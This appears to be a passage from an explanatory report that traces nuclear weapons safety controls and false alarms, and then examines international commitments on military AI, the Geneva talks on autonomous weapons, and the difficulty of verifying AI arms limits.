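No laboratory could build enough parts to prove a failure rate of one in a million by testing. Wolfgang explains that designers instead put two safety systems in series. If each system fails in one in a thousand accidents, independently of the other, both will fail in one in a million. This calculation is wrong if the same fire can defeat both systems in the same way, so designers try to use a different mechanism for each.

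### Why the repairs took until 1990

Walske wrote that he expected his limits to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon. But the limits applied to new designs, and thousands of older weapons remained in service.

The push to fix them came from a few engineers at Sandia. In the mid-1960s one of them, Tom Brumleve, wrote a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". Managers recalled it and kept a single copy on file, though early in 1968 a vice-president invited him to help review the laboratory's safety work. Other engineers then burned and crushed weapon parts in tests and found that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity and that melted solder could flow and reconnect a circuit.

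In 1974 Glenn Fowler, another Sandia vice-president, argued in a letter that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be refitted or retired. Stevens describes the official response as "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia staff showed senior officials a board of burned parts, some took it as an attack on their management and reacted angrily. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted in principle that four types of weapon needed urgent attention. A Sandia study completed in 1987 still listed all four as a concern.

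The officials who delayed did so because no weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and because money spent refitting old bombs could not go toward new ones. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from a disarmament group, later made the economic argument more bluntly, judging that safety upgrades saved far fewer lives per dollar than other federal safety spending. That may have been true in the mid-1990s, when bombers no longer stood on alert with nuclear weapons and a crash was much less likely, but the argument is weaker for the 1970s. It also depends on an estimate of how likely an explosion was, which the Sandia engineers complained nobody could calculate for the older weapons.

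Engineers had more power over new weapons. Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, refused to approve new designs that lacked the modern safety devices, according to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013). Users could still disable these devices after they were installed. The B61-5 bomb was the first with the full design, but the ageing F-4 fighters that carried it could not send its unique signal in flight. Stevens thought ground crews should send the signal as late as possible. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb, which left weapons on alert with one of their two main safety features disabled.

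The limits were easier to enforce before a weapon entered service. In 1972 a safety committee found that the Army's planned anti-missile system did not meet them. The Army appealed to Walske with a slide that showed a weaker limit than his own, and he ordered a special assessment. An analyst then discovered that one stray electrical connection could fire the launch circuits of the system's Sprint missile. The Army had to correct the fault, and safety rules kept each warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo.

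The W69, the warhead of a short-range missile, was the last of the older weapons to come off the alert bombers. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn about it in 1989. In 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post exposed the problem. By the end of that year Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, had permanently forbidden crews to load the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

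### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

Locks and strong links cannot prevent a war that a president orders because of a false warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. The command later moved its software testing to a separate site. This removed one cause of false alarms, but a faulty computer chip caused others in June 1980, and engineers added better error checks to the warning messages.

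On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. Soviet engineers corrected the system, but the government kept the incident secret, so other countries could not learn from it until after the Cold War.

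In both cases people had a second source of information and time to consult it. Petrov might have found it much harder to dismiss a false report of 500 missiles.

### Sagan's test of two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan used such episodes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories of accidents. High reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations with very good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to the theory, people can run dangerous technology safely if leaders put safety first, add backups, train staff thoroughly and learn from mistakes.

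Charles Perrow, in his more pessimistic normal accident theory, argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A backup may even make such a system less safe by adding another part that can interact with the rest.

Nuclear weapons seemed a favourable case for high reliability theory. The armed forces had discipline, money and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had exploded by accident. Sagan therefore studied near misses and how the organisations behaved afterwards. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators reported a missile launched from Cuba because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, exercise data again appeared as a real attack. Sagan saw the repeated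 error as evidence that the organisations had not learned well.

Sagan used Thule as an example of a backup that created a danger. The B-52 had been circling there partly to watch over the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If it had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, just as they would in an attack. Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow's theory better.

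Todd La Porte, a leading high reliability researcher, replied that Sagan had tested a straw man. He said that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations achieved excellent records, and had never promised that the same methods would guarantee safety elsewhere. Another objection is that normal accident theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always respond to a good record by saying the accident has not happened yet.

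The absence of accidental nuclear explosions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 9% per accident. Some of those accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the weapons lacked their nuclear capsules, so the risk for complete weapons could be even higher.

The years of delay over the older bombs support Sagan's view of how organisations learn. The design that eventually replaced them partly fits both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory. Plummer and Greenwood write that it reduced the number of parts on which safety depends and made those parts respond predictably in a fire. This simplified the weapon in the way that mattered most for accidents, as Perrow's theory would recommend. But Sandia's engineers needed a persistent safety culture inside their laboratory,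 of the kind that high reliability researchers describe, to achieve it.

### What got controls adopted

The table compares five changes by what prompted them and what they cost the people who operated the weapons.

| Change | What prompted it | Cost to operators | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks in Europe | A congressional visit | Small, because units in the field could hold the code | 18 months from the visit to the order |
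| Numerical limits for new weapons | Accidents, and a badly worded requirement | None expected | About two years after Palomares |
| End of airborne alert | Repeated crashes | Small by 1968, because missiles had taken over | Seven years after Goldsboro |
| Secret codes for Minuteman | A plan to employ fewer crews | It saved staff | 15 years after the missile entered service |
| Removal of the W69 from alert bombers | Engineers, Congress and the press | Fewer weapons ready to use | 16 years after Fowler's letter |

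Accidents alone did not bring quick change. The flights continued after Goldsboro, which was probably the closest call of the three crashes. Kennedy ordered the locks for Europe faster than officials made any other change in the table, and his order did not follow an accident.

Controls tended to come into use sooner when they reduced readiness only slightly, but the Minuteman missile codes were an exception. They would have barely delayed a launch, yet Strategic Air Command did not use them until they helped it save money. Commanders may have cared as much about who controlled the weapons as about how fast they could use them.

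Where operators did object to safety controls, civilians with independent authority were decisive in overcoming their resistance. Stevens reports that the only civilian with a vote on the weapon safety study groups filed more than 90% of the minority opinions. One civilian member, Richard Shay, was alone in opposing the Navy's plan for its Polaris submarines in the early 1970s. He believed that a knowledgeable sailor could get past the metal shields around the launch circuits and fire a missile. Walske sided with him, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

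The engineers mattered because they had a workable device ready when someone with power wanted one. Agnew could offer Congress a lock in 1961 because Wilkes had already invented the switch. Peurifoy also had a solution, but for 15 years no official would impose it. By the time Cheney did, the Cold War was ending and keeping bombers on alert was less valuable than it had been in 1974, so it is hard to say how much of his decision was due to the pressure and how much to that change.

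## International commitments and the problem of verification

The United States could fit locks to its own nuclear weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. It is harder for rivals to agree on shared limits, because each side wants evidence that the other is keeping to them. Since 2023, states have made several promises about military AI, but none is a treaty or provides for inspections.

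### Voluntary promises

The main American initiative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. They agreed, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon already had rules on most of these points, so the declaration was mainly a request for other armed forces to adopt similar ones. It does not require states to report on what they have done, and a state can abandon it without notice.

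The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

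The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI by large majorities, but they are recommendations. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. A 2024 resolution covered all military AI. In December 2025, another resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6. The United States, which had voted for the first one, joined Russia in voting against it.

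| Commitment | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join | Did not join |
| Hague call to action, 2023 | Joined | Joined | Did not join |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| A Coruña document, 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join |
| First UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | In favour | Abstained | Against |
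| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | Joined | Joined | No equivalent pledge |

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A protocol legally binds the states that ratify it, so one on autonomous weapons would be firmer than anything in the table. The convention's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. From 2024 an expert group worked on "elements of an instrument", under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be binding. The mandate ran out in 2026, and a review conference in Geneva that November had to decide the next step.

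In October, 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, they wanted an expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the conference. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

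- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would largely codify existing law.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding.
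- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group has until 2028 to draft a text, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

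Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections from the first day. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats quoted in the Guardian said that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the Americans also suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

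China was among the states that said they supported or would accept a new protocol, but this may commit it to very little. In a 2022 paper, China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own capabilities. A weapon would apparently need all five features to be banned, so the drone in the earlier example, which hunts one model of tank while a soldier watches and can call it off, would be allowed.

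Counts of the treaty's supporters also need care, partly because a government can favour negotiations without having decided to accept the outcome. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the coalition's worldwide total as 130. France and Germany joined October's call for a negotiating mandate, yet the Guardian listed both among the states that resisted a new law in November.

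Supporters could take the treaty to another forum, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. States did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can change what most countries do, but members that border a rival outside the treaty have the most reason to leave.

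### Human control of nuclear launch

The narrowest international commitment, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, also has the best chance of holding. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it in Lima on 16 November 2024. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) links their statement to the American framework issued three weeks earlier, which banned removing the human "in the loop" from such decisions. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has made no equivalent public pledge.

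States give up little by promising to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and a state that kept the promise would not fall behind a rival that did not. The racing model, in which each side cuts safety to get ahead, therefore fits this decision poorly, except where a leader fears that a first strike would destroy the command system before anyone could respond.

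The Soviet Union had that fear, and in the 1980s it introduced Perimeter, a system that leaders could switch on in a crisis. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter kept a human in the loop, but those officers would have been acting almost entirely on information from the system.

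The United States has little law on AI and nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it attached no penalty. The 2024 framework went further but is no longer in force. If enacted, the ban on AI launch decisions in the Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would be firmer.

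These promises differ in what they cover. The 2024 framework covered actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, and the Seoul blueprint used similar language. So did the first version of the Political Declaration, but the State Department removed the clause in November 2023. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision itself. On a literal reading, their statement allows AI to interpret the radar data, estimate how many missiles are coming, recommend a response and choose the targets, as long as a person gives the order.

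An AI warning system could detect every real attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms would still be false. A president who has eight minutes to decide, and has heard that the system is right 99.99% of the time, could easily conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. Stanislav Petrov rejected a false alarm in 1983 partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. If AI had merged the radar and satellite data into a single assessment, an officer might have no independent source to check.

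Trump and Xi may have widened the commitment when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who sends out a thousand autonomous drones would satisfy the narrower version, even though the drones make the individual decisions to attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

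The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and discussed nuclear arms with him, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Russia does not appear to have made a pledge on AI and nuclear launch since then.

### How inspectors check nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control did not depend on trust. The most recent treaty between the United States and Russia, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It worked in steps:

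1. The two sides agreed on what to count. Each warhead on a missile counted as one, and a bomber also counted as one, however many weapons it could carry.
2. Every six months they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location and an identifying number for each. They also notified each other of moves and changes in between.
3. Each side used its own satellites to check the lists, and the treaty forbade interfering with them.
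4. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile. The hosts covered its warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers.
5. A joint commission dealt with disputes.

Inspectors can detect cheating without checking every weapon. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles at random over a year. They have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of missing every illegal one, and so a 65% chance of catching the state. After 30 checks, the chance of catching it rises to 96%. A state planning to cheat must also worry about satellites, defectors and intercepted messages.

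Arms control negotiators chose limits they could check. In 1972, the first agreement on strategic missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union limited silos and submarine launch tubes, because satellites could see them and neither side would accept foreign inspectors. It did not limit the number of warheads, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. On-site inspections of missiles began only after a 1987 treaty.

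Even this system depended on politics. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Why AI is harder to check

Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 autonomous drones. Inspectors visit a depot and find 5,000 identical aircraft. The hosts say 4,000 of them have ordinary software and need a pilot. The inspectors test 30 of those and find nothing wrong, but that evening technicians load the autonomous software onto all 4,000.

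An inspection of missiles remains informative for some time, because adding warheads takes cranes, trucks, trained crews and warheads from a guarded store. Drone software can be changed quickly, so inspectors learn only what was installed that day. They also could not confiscate every copy of the software, since a copy fits on a memory stick and a state can keep as many as it likes.

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a single setting, as with the Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on their own once jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A treaty that counts every drone capable of acting autonomously would cover thousands that armies use under human control, but if it counts only those that do act autonomously, inspectors have to know how crews will use them in a war.

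Secrecy also makes verification difficult. Inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide how they work, but to confirm that software cannot choose its own targets, they would need to examine or test it thoroughly. A rival with that access might copy the software or discover which camouflage pattern fools it. Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell what the software can do, because engineers often cannot explain how a large model reaches its results.

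Decision-support systems are even harder to verify. A targeting program runs on ordinary servers inside a headquarters, and satellites cannot detect whether the officers there take two minutes or 20 seconds to approve a strike.

### Logs, hotlines and limits on use

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks instead of inspecting weapons. For each attack, the weapon would save a file containing its sensor images, the time and the identity of the person who approved the attack. A computer would turn this file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The state would immediately send the code to an international body and keep the file secret. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, the state would hand over the file, and the body would check that it matched the code.

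Logs protect secrets much better than an inspection does, and they would make it hard to invent an approval months afterwards. They would not show that the weapon's record was accurate when it was made, or that the approving officer had looked at the target. A state could also use unregistered weapons for attacks it wanted to hide. Logs would therefore be most useful to a government that wants to prove its innocence or investigate its own forces.

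Incident channels require even less openness. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely but do not define an incident. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone boat to ram an American ship, Beijing could use the channel to explain the fault before Washington responded.

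A crisis call helps only if the other side answers and its explanation is believed. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state that had ordered a ramming would also have every reason to blame the software. Relations between the two countries limit cooperation too. Trump rejected calls for it days after the Washington summit, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

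A treaty could also restrict how states use autonomous weapons while letting them own the technology. It might ban autonomous attacks on people, or confine autonomous weapons to areas without civilians. Inspectors would then not have to count weapons in peacetime, which avoids the problem of the 5,000 identical drones. Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts some defensive weapons only if they do not target people.

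An old precedent, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The main powers kept large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Both victims lacked the means to retaliate in kind, which suggests that much of the restraint under the protocol came from fear of retaliation.

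A gas attack leaves traces in soil and blood, but a crater looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Investigators of a suspected autonomous attack would therefore need the weapon's records, an intact drone, or a witness from the unit that launched it.

### Two conventions, one with inspectors

Two later treaties banned possession as well, and they are the nearest thing to a comparison of arms control with and without verification.

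| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely; a small office supports the members | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with its own inspectors |
| What states must declare | Nothing by treaty; they later agreed to exchange some information | Stockpiles, production sites and relevant chemical plants |
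| Main achievement | A nearly universal legal ban | Destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, completed in 2023 |
| Worst known breach | A vast secret Soviet programme | Repeated use by Syria after it joined |

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the convention gave them no right to visit the site. The programme's scale became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

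Inspectors did not stop all cheating on chemical weapons either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some back. Its forces used sarin and chlorine in later attacks. In 2018 attackers used a nerve agent of Soviet origin in the English city of Salisbury, about five months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stocks.

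The inspectors had more effect after a suspicion arose. In Syria they took samples, contradicted the government's account and eventually named the units responsible, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. By contrast, the argument over whether tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak lasted more than a decade. Verification also let states that were willing to disarm prove it, which is how most of the 72,000 tonnes came to be destroyed.

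The comparison is imperfect. By the 1990s most armies thought gas had little military value, which made destroying it easier to accept. Biological facilities are also harder to inspect, because vaccine plants and weapons plants use similar equipment and a state can grow a new stock from a small sample. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI resembles biology in all these respects, and governments make the same objections to inspecting it.

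### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

Critics argue that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the analogy to hold. A nuclear weapon has one purpose and needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make and inspectors can track. Horowitz has instead compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, technologies that spread through an entire economy. Private companies develop most AI, and the same model may plan supply convoys and rank targets. These critics therefore consider an AI version of New START impractical, and warn that pursuing one could distract governments from rules they can actually apply, such as testing their own systems.

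The argument is right about counting, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore nuclear history, much of which did not involve counting weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles. In 1972 their navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea, without limiting the size of either fleet. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is a similar measure, and it does not depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon.

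Some AI may be easier to verify because it depends on scarce hardware. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that satellites can see. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that, if states prepared in advance, verifying an agreement on this kind of AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was. States would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could expand once leaders wanted it. The 15 years between satellite checks in 1972 and missile inspections in 1987 suggest how long such preparations can take.

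Baker's argument covers the large language models that armed forces now buy, at least while states are training them. It does not help with copies of a finished model, or with the small program that lets a drone recognise a tank. An engineer can train such a program on a few chips and install it in minutes.
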